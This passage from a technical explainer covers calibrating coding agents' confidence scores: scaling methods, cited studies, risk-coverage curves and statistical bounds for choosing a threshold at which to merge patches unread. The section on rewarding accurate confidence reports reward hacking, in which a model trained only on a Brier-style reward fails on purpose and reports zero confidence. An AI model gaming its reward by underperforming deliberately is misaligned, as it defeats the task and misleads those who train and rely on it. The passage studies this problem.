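*g*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*)).

The number *b* shifts all the confidences up or down, and *a* spreads them out or squeezes them together. The engineer picks the *a* and *b* that make the labels in her fitting set most probable, which means minimising

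−Σ [*yᵢ* ln *g*(*cᵢ*) + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *g*(*cᵢ*))].

This is logistic regression with one input, and any statistics package can fit it. For the ten invented runs, *a* is 1.79 and *b* is −3.84.

*Temperature scaling* only divides the log-odds by a number *T*, so it is Platt scaling with *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0. The best *T* for the ten runs is 5.3.

*Isotonic regression* assumes no formula, only that the success rate never falls as confidence rises. The engineer sorts the runs from lowest to highest confidence and starts with each run's label as its estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one after it, she replaces both with their average, and she repeats this until none is. In the ten runs, the four lowest all failed and stay at 0. Run 6 succeeded but run 5, just above it, failed, so both become 0.5. The same happens to runs 4 and 3. Runs 2 and 1 both succeeded and stay at 1.

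| Run | Success label | Raw | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0 |
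| 10 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |

Platt scaling lowers the mean confidence from 0.80 to 0.40, which equals the observed success rate. The two always match on the runs used for fitting, because *b* can take any value. Temperature scaling lowers the mean only to 0.58. It pulls every confidence towards 0.5 but cannot move any past it, so it can't calibrate an agent that usually fails and nearly always reports more than 0.5.

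Isotonic regression gives these ten runs an ECE of zero. The step for patches rated 0.96 or higher is based on two runs, too few to conclude that such patches always work. The engineer must measure the correction's ECE on her testing set.

The number of labelled runs needed depends on how much the method has to estimate. Measuring a success rate of around 35% to within 10 points takes about 90 independent runs, and no correction can get the general level right with far fewer. Platt scaling must also estimate the slope *a*. When confidence ranks runs only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.58, it takes around 200 runs to distinguish that slope from zero. Isotonic regression estimates a separate success rate for each step, so five steps need about 90 runs each. These numbers are rough guides.

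| Method | What the engineer fits | Independent labelled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | About 100 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | 100 to 200 |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | 500 or more |

### Why a correction can't improve the ranking

A function *g* is strictly increasing if a higher input always gives a higher output. If such a function is used to correct confidences, then for any two runs, *cᵢ* > *cⱼ* exactly when *g*(*cᵢ*) > *g*(*cⱼ*), and equal confidences stay equal. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it doesn't change. Since *cᵢ* ≥ *t* exactly when *g*(*cᵢ*) ≥ *g*(*t*), every threshold *t* on the raw confidences accepts the same runs as the threshold *g*(*t*) on the corrected ones, with the same coverage and selective risk. The risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage for all thresholds, therefore doesn't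 change either.

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when *a* is positive, so neither changes the order of the runs by confidence. With the Platt correction above, the old threshold of 0.90 becomes about 0.53 and still accepts runs 1 to 4.

The correction does help the engineer choose a threshold from her losses. Under Chow's rule, she should merge a patch without reading it only when it has at least a 90% chance of working. A corrected confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a raw confidence of about 0.967, so only the patch from run 1 qualifies. Without the correction, she would have merged four patches, one of them broken.

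Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two runs, but it can create ties. Runs 3 to 6 now share a confidence of 0.5, so she must accept all four or none, and coverage jumps from 0.2 to 0.6. The new risk-coverage curve therefore keeps only some of the old curve's points. AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.917 because it counts a tied success and failure as half a correct ranking. The method chose the ties using the labels of these same runs, so the gain is unlikely to hold on new ones.

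A correction can also change the ranking if it isn't a single increasing function. If confidence tends to be higher on failed runs than on successful ones in the fitting data, Platt scaling gives a negative *a* and reverses the order. If the engineer fits one correction for tax changes and another for text corrections, a tax change at 0.9 may end up below a text correction at 0.7, although the order within each kind of task stays the same.

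### An accurate average with little sorting

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the confidence scores from GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews of finished patches. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 achieved with the bug-finding prompt. AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the scaling preserved the ranking of the scores.

Because the model's confidence barely separates good patches from bad ones, the corrected confidences have to stay close to its 35% success rate. If the log-odds for good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.58 about two-thirds of the corrected confidences fall between 0.29 and 0.42, and hardly any exceed 0.5. Even at an AUROC of 0.70, the top of the 95% interval, few would exceed 0.7. The engineer would learn, correctly, that about a third of the patches work, but no patch would come near her threshold of 0.90, so she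 would have to read them all.

Kaddour and colleagues don't report whether they tested the correction on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. If they fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks, a very low ECE was almost guaranteed, because Platt scaling makes the average confidence equal to the success rate and most of the corrected confidences would fall in one or two bins. If they fitted it on 50 tasks and tested it on the other 50, the success rates of the two halves would typically differ by about 8 points by chance, and an ECE of 0.01 would have been lucky. The figure supports their point that a simple correction can remove the average overconfidence, but it is weak evidence of how well the correction would work on new patches.

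### Millions of suggestions in a code editor

*Quality and Trust in LLM-generated Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models were mostly poorly calibrated when completing lines, writing functions and repairing bugs, and that Platt scaling could improve their calibration. The study used older models, such as Codex and GPT-3.5, and tested them on benchmarks and stored code rather than with people at work.

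Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, studied calibration in programmers' editors. They used Mellum, a small model from the software company JetBrains that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. They measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the suggestion's token probabilities. They fitted Platt scaling on about 20,000 examples in Java, Python and Kotlin, labeled by how closely the suggestion matched the real code. They then tested it on 24.8 million suggestions shown on 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025, labeled by whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. Programmers accepted 26% of them.

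| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| Platt scaling | 0.092 | 0.195 |
| Always 26% | 0 | 0.192 |

Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error, but the corrected confidence still did slightly worse than a constant forecast. The paper's abstract concludes that Platt scaling "does not, on average, improve the reliability" of confidence, which is too harsh because ECE fell sharply in all three languages. The results support the narrower conclusion that, even after correction, token probabilities barely helped predict which suggestions programmers would accept.

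Part of the shortfall comes from fitting the correction to one label and testing it on another. An ECE of 0.092 accounts for at least 0.092², or about 0.008, of the Brier score. A correction fitted to acceptance could remove that 0.008 and lower the score to about 0.187 or less, roughly 3% better than the constant forecast. Fitting a separate correction for each language improved ECE for Python but worsened it for Java.

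Koohestani and colleagues also updated the correction for each programmer as new decisions came in. ECE fell to 0.066, and the Brier score was on average 2% better than that of a forecast based on the running acceptance rate. A correction for each programmer-project pair did about as well for busy projects, but was 4% worse than that forecast for projects with little data.

The programmers did not see the corrected confidence while working, so the study did not test whether it helped them. In a survey with mock-ups of two designs, 153 professional developers gave both a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. Acceptance, like merging, is also only a rough measure of correctness. A suggestion of a line or two is much simpler than an agent's run, so the study is better evidence about Platt scaling than about agents.

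### Learning from the whole run

A predictor can beat the raw confidence's ranking if it uses more than one number per run. *Holistic Trajectory Calibration*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a complete run. They cover

- how confidence changes from step to step;
- how much token probabilities vary within a step;
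- the values at the first and last steps;
- the number of steps and their length.

A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It works like Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. With few runs, that many weights would fit noise, so the method penalises large weights. A reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.

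Zhang and colleagues tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting it on some runs and testing it on the rest. The agents used tools to answer questions from SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HLE (some of the hardest expert questions available). Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

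| Questions | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last step's token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | 48 features, reduced version | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated by the agent | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last step's token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
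| | 48 features, reduced version | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Stated by the agent | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | Last step's token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | 48 features, reduced version | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

Discrimination improved clearly on SimpleQA and GPQA. On HLE, ECE fell sharply, but the Brier score suggests that the predictor mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds. If an agent's confidences are all too high by about the same amount, its Brier score is roughly ECE² plus the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. From the temperature-scaled rows, we can therefore estimate that the constant forecast would score about 0.17 on SimpleQA, 0.24 on GPQA and 0.09 on HLE. The 48-feature predictor's Brier score is about a fifth lower than this on SimpleQA, a tenth lower on GPQA and no lower on HLE.

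A constant-forecast score of 0.09 implies a success rate of about 10% on HLE. This also explains why temperature scaling did so badly there, since it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it and so leaves a gap of at least 0.4 between that confidence and the success rate.

The most important feature varied across the study's eight benchmarks, but it was usually a value from the first or last step, and on GPQA these values dominated. Measures of change between steps entered the model most often overall. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 labelled runs, the logistic regression had lower and steadier errors than five more flexible methods, including two neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities. A few hundred runs therefore seem to be enough for a method this simple.

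Zhang and colleagues also tested predictors on question sets they weren't trained on, without refitting them. A predictor trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, better than the 0.082 of one trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, it did worse than one trained on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.304 instead of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.629 instead of 0.706. When they applied a predictor trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, to HLE, ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504, but AUROC was 0.645, practically the same as the 0.644 from training on HLE. The predictor still ranked HLE runs about as well as one trained on HLE, but its overall level of confidence was wrong. A Platt correction fitted on some labelled HLE runs should fix most of that error.

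They then trained one predictor on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a predictor trained on GAIA, and they present it as a possible universal layer for agents. However, its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686, and its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 obtained by giving every run a confidence of 0.5.

The invoicing engineer could try this approach if her supplier provides token probabilities. None of the eight benchmarks involves repairing software, so she would have to train the predictor on her own runs and compare it with plain Platt scaling.

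### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train an agent to report better confidences, rather than correcting them afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A natural reward for confidence is the Brier score with its sign reversed, −(*c* − *y*)², because an agent maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of success.

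Used alone, this reward encourages an agent to fail on purpose, because the easiest way to get the maximum reward of zero is to fail with a confidence of 0. An agent could submit an empty patch every time, report a confidence of 0, and be perfectly calibrated. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with this reward alone on four sets of reading and mathematics questions. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on all of them.

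Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer helps only if it is large enough. If the confidence penalty has weight *k*, a model that answers correctly with probability *p*, and says so, can expect

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

For *k* = 1 this is *p*², which always rises with *p*, so a better answer always earns a higher reward. For *k* = 2 it is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. The model then does better on hard questions by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues removed some of the source texts from a set of reading questions. On that set, accuracy with *k* = 2 was 10% on the hard questions and 53% on the easy ones, compared with 21% and 63% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Results with *k* = 1 were nearly the same as for that model. The problem with *k* = 2 appeared on only some sets of questions, so a developer can't rule it out with one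 test.

Hathidara applies the idea to agents, labelling every step with the outcome of the whole run. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted each household task in ALFWorld six times and stated a confidence *c* with every action. Each step earned 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training compared each step's reward and each attempt's success with their averages over the six attempts. Success and the confidence penalty had equal weight, as with *k* = 1, and the agent's success rate did stay at about 20%.

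ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across the four variants of the confidence reward. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. A control agent, rewarded for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, had an ECE of 0.43 and an AUROC of 0.708, so the gains come from the confidence reward.

The variants differ in ECE because two of them add a bonus of 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), which is highest at 0.5, to keep confidences away from 0 and 1. When this is added to the plain Brier reward, an agent whose chance of success is *p* does best by reporting (*p* + 0.2)/1.4 instead of *p*, which is 18% when *p* is 5.7%. Both variants ended with a mean confidence of 16% and an ECE of about 0.11. The other two reward confidences for differing from the group's average, and ended with a mean confidence of 8% and an ECE of about 0.05.

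### How much of the gain is the base rate

Before training, the agent's mean confidence was 0.418 above the share of steps that belonged to successful runs, and ECE was 0.419. That share was only 5.7%, although 20% of runs succeeded, because failed runs were much longer. Nearly all of the calibration error was constant overconfidence, which a Platt correction could have removed without training the agent.

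The Brier score supports the same conclusion. It fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but over all steps the trained confidences are only about as good as a constant forecast. Between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, depending on the agent, and always forecasting that rate would also score between 0.044 and 0.054. Over the first three steps, the trained confidences do somewhat better than a constant forecast, scoring 0.137 to 0.157 compared with 0.15 to 0.16.

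### Difficulty, position and foresight

An AUROC for steps can be high even if the agent cannot judge its current attempt. Suppose the invoicing agent is more confident on steps from successful runs than on steps from failed ones. The successful runs may have had easier bugs, or the agent may grow less confident as any run goes on, and failed runs contain more late steps. The agent's confidence shows what Hathidara calls attempt-level foresight only if it distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same bug.

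In ALFWorld, ranking steps by how early they come predicts success with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence, and does at least as well as the confidence of any trained variant. Hathidara therefore reports results for the first three steps, where this position baseline drops to 0.50, and calculates AUROC in several ways. The pooled version compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one. The between-task version gives every step of a task that task's average confidence, so it measures only whether the agent is more confident on easier tasks. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and a stricter form compares them only at the same step number.

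| Comparison | Untrained | Four trained variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within tasks at the same step number, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

The trained agents recognised hard tasks better and earlier than the untrained agent. In a test on 64 tasks, the untrained agent always chose its most probable output and reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task. The trained agents gave some tasks higher confidence than others at that step, before they had feedback on any action. The success rate among the most confident tenth of early steps rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it.

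The trained variants didn't get better at predicting which attempts at a task would succeed. Hathidara chose in advance to use within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test, and no variant passed it. Among tasks with mixed results both before and after training, the estimated changes are all slightly negative. Only 7 to 13 tasks qualify, but the 95% intervals still exclude a gain of more than about 0.06.

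Even the between-task gain is modest, since only one of the four variants shows a statistically significant gain. If an operator ran only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, about 36% of runs would succeed with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones.

The result was more hopeful in TextWorld, another text game. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, on tasks where the comparison was possible both before and after training. But across all such tasks, the trained agent reached only 0.506, practically chance, while the control agent reached 0.517. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the confidence reward.

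Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs instead of live ones, which takes minutes instead of hours. The pooled AUROC rose from near chance to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. On the same steps, a formula using only the step number and output length did better in ALFWorld (0.79) and TextWorld (0.86) but worse in WebShop (0.80). The choice of reward made little difference in WebShop, where six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88.

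Before training, the average entropy of the agent's tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, entropy ranked steps worse than chance in TextWorld and WebShop, because the agent had become more certain of its wording on steps that led to failure. Engineers who rely on token probabilities should therefore test them again after any retraining.

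These results all come from small models in text environments, with one live training run per variant. This training also requires access to the model's weights, which the invoicing engineer doesn't have if she buys her agent from a supplier. A future coding agent that learned the same skill could help her decide which bugs to hand over, but it would be much less help in choosing between two patches for the same bug.

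## Measuring selective risk as the threshold moves

A corrected confidence tells the engineer how often patches with that rating work. To decide how many patches to merge unread, she also needs the selective risk at each threshold she might choose, which the *risk-coverage curve* plots against coverage. She can draw it from labelled runs in three steps:

1. Sort the runs from the highest confidence to the lowest.
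2. Accept the top run, then the top two, then the top three, until she has accepted them all.
3. At each step, divide the failures accepted so far by the number of runs accepted. The result is the selective risk at that coverage.

For the ten invented runs, this gives:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accepted failures | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 0.3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
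| 0.91 | 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.86 | 0.5 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.82 | 0.6 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 0.76 | 0.7 | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 0.72 | 0.8 | 4 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 0.58 | 0.9 | 5 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| 0.48 | 1.0 | 6 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

### When a stricter threshold raises the risk

Raising the threshold from 0.91 to 0.93 increases the selective risk from 0.25 to 0.33, because it drops run 4, which succeeded, and keeps run 3, which failed. Dropping any group of runs that fails less often than the accepted runs as a whole raises the risk among the rest.

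In a small sample, most such rises are noise. They are largest at the left end of the curve, which the engineer cares about most, because each point there depends on only a handful of runs. If a rise persists over hundreds of runs, the agent does fail more often in some range of high confidence than in the range below it. For instance, it might report 100% mainly on patches it hasn't checked.

Ties cause a different problem, because the engineer has to accept all the runs that share a confidence or none of them. Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates clustered near 100%, but only about 20% of those runs succeeded. If 90 of an agent's 100 runs share a confidence of 100%, even the strictest threshold accepts those 90, and lower thresholds can only add the other ten. The curve therefore has no points below 90% coverage.

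Rounding the ten confidences to the nearest 0.1 has a milder effect. Runs 1 and 2 now share a confidence of 1.0, and runs 3, 4 and 5 share 0.9. Coverage jumps from 0.2, where the risk is 0, to 0.5, where it is 0.40, and the point with a risk of 0.25 disappears. The engineer should plot only the point at the end of each tied group, because software that adds tied runs one at a time draws a curve that depends on the row order in her file.

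She could also accept some of the tied runs at random, as in the optimal strategy that Franc and colleagues derived. To reach a risk of 0.25, she would accept each of the three runs at 0.9 with probability 0.4. On average she accepts 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2 runs, of which 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 fail, and 0.8/3.2 is 0.25. Her coverage is 0.32 instead of 0.20, but the good patch among the three is no more likely to be accepted than either bad one. If the tied runs have the highest confidence, accepting only some of them at random gives lower coverage than accepting them all, with the same expected risk.

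### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many agents or confidence methods often reduce the curve to the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). For *n* runs without ties, it is the mean of the *n* selective risks:

AURC = (1/*n*) Σ *r_k*,

where *r_k* is the failure rate among the *k* most confident runs. The ten risks in the table add up to 3.40, so the AURC is 0.340. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the average selective risk for a user who picks a coverage at random, with every coverage equally likely.

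AURC depends on how often the agent fails as well as on how it ranks its runs. If the ten runs were in perfect order, with the four successes first, the risks would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/3, 3/7, 1/2, 5/9 and 3/5, and the AURC would be 0.262. With random ordering, the expected risk is 0.6 at every coverage, so the expected AURC is 0.6. The *excess AURC* is the difference from perfect ordering, here 0.340 − 0.262 = 0.078. Princeton University converts it into a score between random ordering (0) and perfect ordering (1):

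1 − (0.340 − 0.262)/(0.600 − 0.262) = 0.77.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) reverses the scale, using 0 for perfect ordering and 1 for random ordering, so the ten runs would score 0.23. The paper studies a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra and ranks the correct molecule first only 13% of the time. Uncertainty about which candidate molecule was correct scored 0.35, while uncertainty about the individual chemical features the model predicted scored above 0.9, barely better than random. A user who wants to know whether the final answer is right therefore needs a confidence score for that answer. The result is also a reason to doubt confidence scores built from an agent's separate steps.

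Without this adjustment, an agent that ranks its runs very well can have a worse AURC than one that ranks them at random. An agent that fails 65% of the time and ranks its runs perfectly has an AURC of about 0.28. An agent that fails 20% of the time and assigns confidence at random has a better AURC, 0.20, but only the first agent lets the engineer merge some patches with no failures.

### Objections to a single figure

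In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) rewrite AURC as a weighted count of failures. A failure in position *k* from the top contributes

(1/*n*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*),

because it raises the selective risk at its own position and at every later one. Among ten runs, a failure in first place adds 0.293 and a failure in last place adds 0.010. Run 3, in third place, accounts for 0.143 of the total of 0.340. If a faulty test had rejected run 3 by mistake, correcting that one label would lower AURC to 0.197. Zhou and colleagues also prove that AURC is generally biased in finite samples, though it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

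Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to confident failures. As a result, an agent can succeed more often, rank its runs equally well by AUROC and still get a worse AURC. Two more invented agents illustrate the problem, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, in order of confidence:

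| Agent | Labels, most confident first | Success rate | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.22 |

The last column is the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose, the *area under the generalised risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC). At each step, it divides the number of accepted failures by the number of all runs instead of the number of accepted runs. This generalised risk is the probability that a new task is both accepted and failed. For the original ten runs, the values are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.24. Perfect ordering would give 0.21. The difference of 0.03 comes from the three pairs in which a failure ranks above a success. Each pair adds 1/*n*² = 0.01, wherever it occurs in the list.

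Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six data sets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of the data sets. The better measure depends on the use. Agent B rightly scores better on AUGRC because it produces fewer broken patches overall. But an engineer who merges only the two most confident patches in ten would much prefer agent A, whose top two both work, and AURC reflects that preference.

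Both areas average over many thresholds, but someone setting an abstention threshold will use only one. For a particular application, Traub and colleagues recommend the selective risk at a fixed point. She can report the risk at a fixed coverage (3/7, or 0.43, at a coverage of 0.7) or the largest coverage that meets a target risk (0.4 for a target of 25%). When comparing two agents on the same tasks, she should choose the coverage or target in advance, because the curves may cross and the better agent may then depend on that choice.

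### The least that any method must decline

A low target may be out of reach for an agent that often fails, however well it ranks its runs. Let *m* be the failure rate over all tasks, *a* a target risk below *m*, and *φ* the coverage. The accepted failures can make up at most *aφ* of all tasks. The declined failures can make up at most 1 − *φ*, which happens if every declined task would have failed. All failures belong to one of these two groups, so

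*m* ≤ *aφ* + (1 − *φ*).

Solving for the share of declined tasks gives

1 − *φ* ≥ (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) recommends calculating this minimum abstention rate before trying any method. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65% of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, so for a target risk of 10%, the minimum is (0.65 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 61%. Even with a perfect ranking, the engineer would have to read 61 of every 100 patches. The 39 she merged unread would include the 35 that work and about four that don't.

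| Model | Failure rate | Least declined for 10% risk | Least declined for 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 65% | 61% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 76% | 77% |

Wrong labels distort these figures. If faulty tests had wrongly failed 30 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 100 patches, its real failure rate would be 35%, and the minimum abstention rate for a 10% risk would fall to 28%. If the tests had instead passed enough bad patches to hide a real failure rate of 75%, the minimum would rise to 72%.

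Kotte shows that imperfect ranking is the only reason to decline more than the minimum when every label is 1 or 0. It can be a very large one. Suppose again that the log-odds of good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and that 65% of the patches fail:

| AUROC | Largest coverage at 10% selective risk |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | Practically zero |
| 0.70 | 0.03% |
| 0.875 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 28% |
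| 1 | 39% |

The first row has the AUROC of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews. The exact figures depend on the bell curves, but an AUROC that seems good can still leave very little to merge.

### Bounding the risk at one threshold

A selective risk measured on a few accepted runs may be far from the long-run rate. Suppose the engineer chose her threshold before seeing the labels, and *k* of the *n* runs it accepts have failed. An upper bound *b* on the true selective risk is the solution of

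Σ (*n* choose *j*) *bʲ*(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ*, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*.

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures if the true failure rate were *b*. With *δ* = 0.05, any rate above *b* would produce so few failures less than 5% of the time, so she can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *b*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use this formula in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* and call it the tightest possible bound in this setting.

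If no accepted run has failed, the formula reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = *δ*. At a threshold of 0.96, the engineer accepts two of the ten runs, both successful, so *b* = 1 − √0.05, or 78%. At 0.90, one of the four accepted runs failed, and the bound is 75%. With only these ten runs, she can't rule out that most of the patches she would merge are broken.

The number of accepted runs she needs for 95% confidence depends on the target and on how many of them fail:

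| Failures among accepted runs | Accepted runs needed to show risk below 10% | Accepted runs needed to show risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 |

The 59 runs must all be ones the threshold accepts. If it accepts a fifth of the tasks, she needs about 295 labelled runs to get them. She should again count only one run per task.

Even 59 accepted runs are usually too few. If the true selective risk is 2%, which meets a 5% target, the chance that none of the 59 fails is only 30%. With 153 accepted runs and up to three failures allowed, the chance of passing the test rises to 63%.

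A hundred tasks, as in Kaddour and colleagues' study, are therefore too few for a strict target. Showing a risk below 10% takes at least 29 successes. Claude Opus 4.5 had 27 and Gemini 3 Pro had 22, so no ranking could have met the target for either model. GPT-5.2-Codex had 35, but it could have met the target only if at least 29 of them ranked above all 65 failures.

### Why searching for a threshold breaks the bound

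The bound is valid only if the threshold was chosen without using the labels. An engineer who looks at the whole curve and picks the best point will tend to pick one where the measured risk is low partly by luck. Each threshold she tries is another chance for the bound to fall below the true risk.

Suppose an agent's patches fail exactly 10% of the time at every confidence level. If the engineer tests one threshold that accepts 29 runs, the bound will wrongly fall below 10% in about 5% of samples. If she accepts runs one at a time down the list and checks the bound after each, then in about 11% of samples it will fall below 10% at least once in the first 89 runs. The error rate rises slowly because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same runs. It rises faster if she compares prompts or models tested on separate tasks. With 20 such comparisons, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance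 of at least one error is 64%.

*Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when a group of agents can omit a step, such as verification. The system tries a list of thresholds on labelled runs and keeps those where an upper bound on the harm is low enough. Xu and colleagues note that each bound holds for a single threshold and doesn't account for the search, so they report results on separate test tasks. They also use the Wilson bound, an approximation that can be too optimistic when failures are rare. For 59 successes and no failures, it puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 4.4%, compared with 4.95% from the exact formula.

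### Searching without losing the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of tasks and test it once on another. The engineer already has a fitting set and a testing set. She can try any number of thresholds on the fitting set, but if the one she chooses fails on the testing set, she can't try another there and still claim 95% confidence.

If she wants to choose a threshold and test it on the same runs, she can list the candidate thresholds in advance and divide the allowed error probability of 0.05 equally among them. With 20 thresholds, each gets *δ* = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works even though the sets of runs accepted at different thresholds overlap.

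Geifman and El-Yaniv's *selection with guaranteed risk* tries fewer thresholds. It sorts the runs by confidence and tests the middle run's confidence as the threshold. If the bound is below the target, the threshold moves halfway towards accepting everything. Otherwise it moves halfway towards accepting only the top run. The search repeats this until one run is left. With 500 runs it needs only nine tests, so each test gets *δ*/9.

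Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof assumes each threshold is fixed in advance, but the search uses the labels to choose which threshold to try next. This doesn't affect the guarantee if the true risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The guarantee is less secure if an agent's most confident patches do worse than its next most confident ones.

The method worked well on images. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to a classifier with a 6.5% error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold, with a target risk of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%. On another 5,000 or so images, the classifier accepted 79% and got 0.92% of those wrong. But the classifier was already accurate, and they had far more labels than most evaluators of agents can collect.

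*Learn then Test*, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, tests the hypothesis that the risk at each threshold is above the target. A threshold passes if the test rejects that hypothesis. Any valid correction for testing many hypotheses can be used to select thresholds, and Kotte uses one that doesn't divide *δ* among them. It tests thresholds from the strictest to the loosest, each at the full 5%, stops at the first one that doesn't pass, and returns the loosest one that passed. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it tests, which happens at most 5% of the time.

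This method can fail if it starts at too strict a threshold. If the first threshold accepts only ten runs, the upper bound on its risk is at least 26% even if all ten succeeded, so the procedure stops immediately and returns no threshold. For a 5% target, the engineer should start at a threshold where she expects at least 60 accepted runs, and choose it before looking at any labels.

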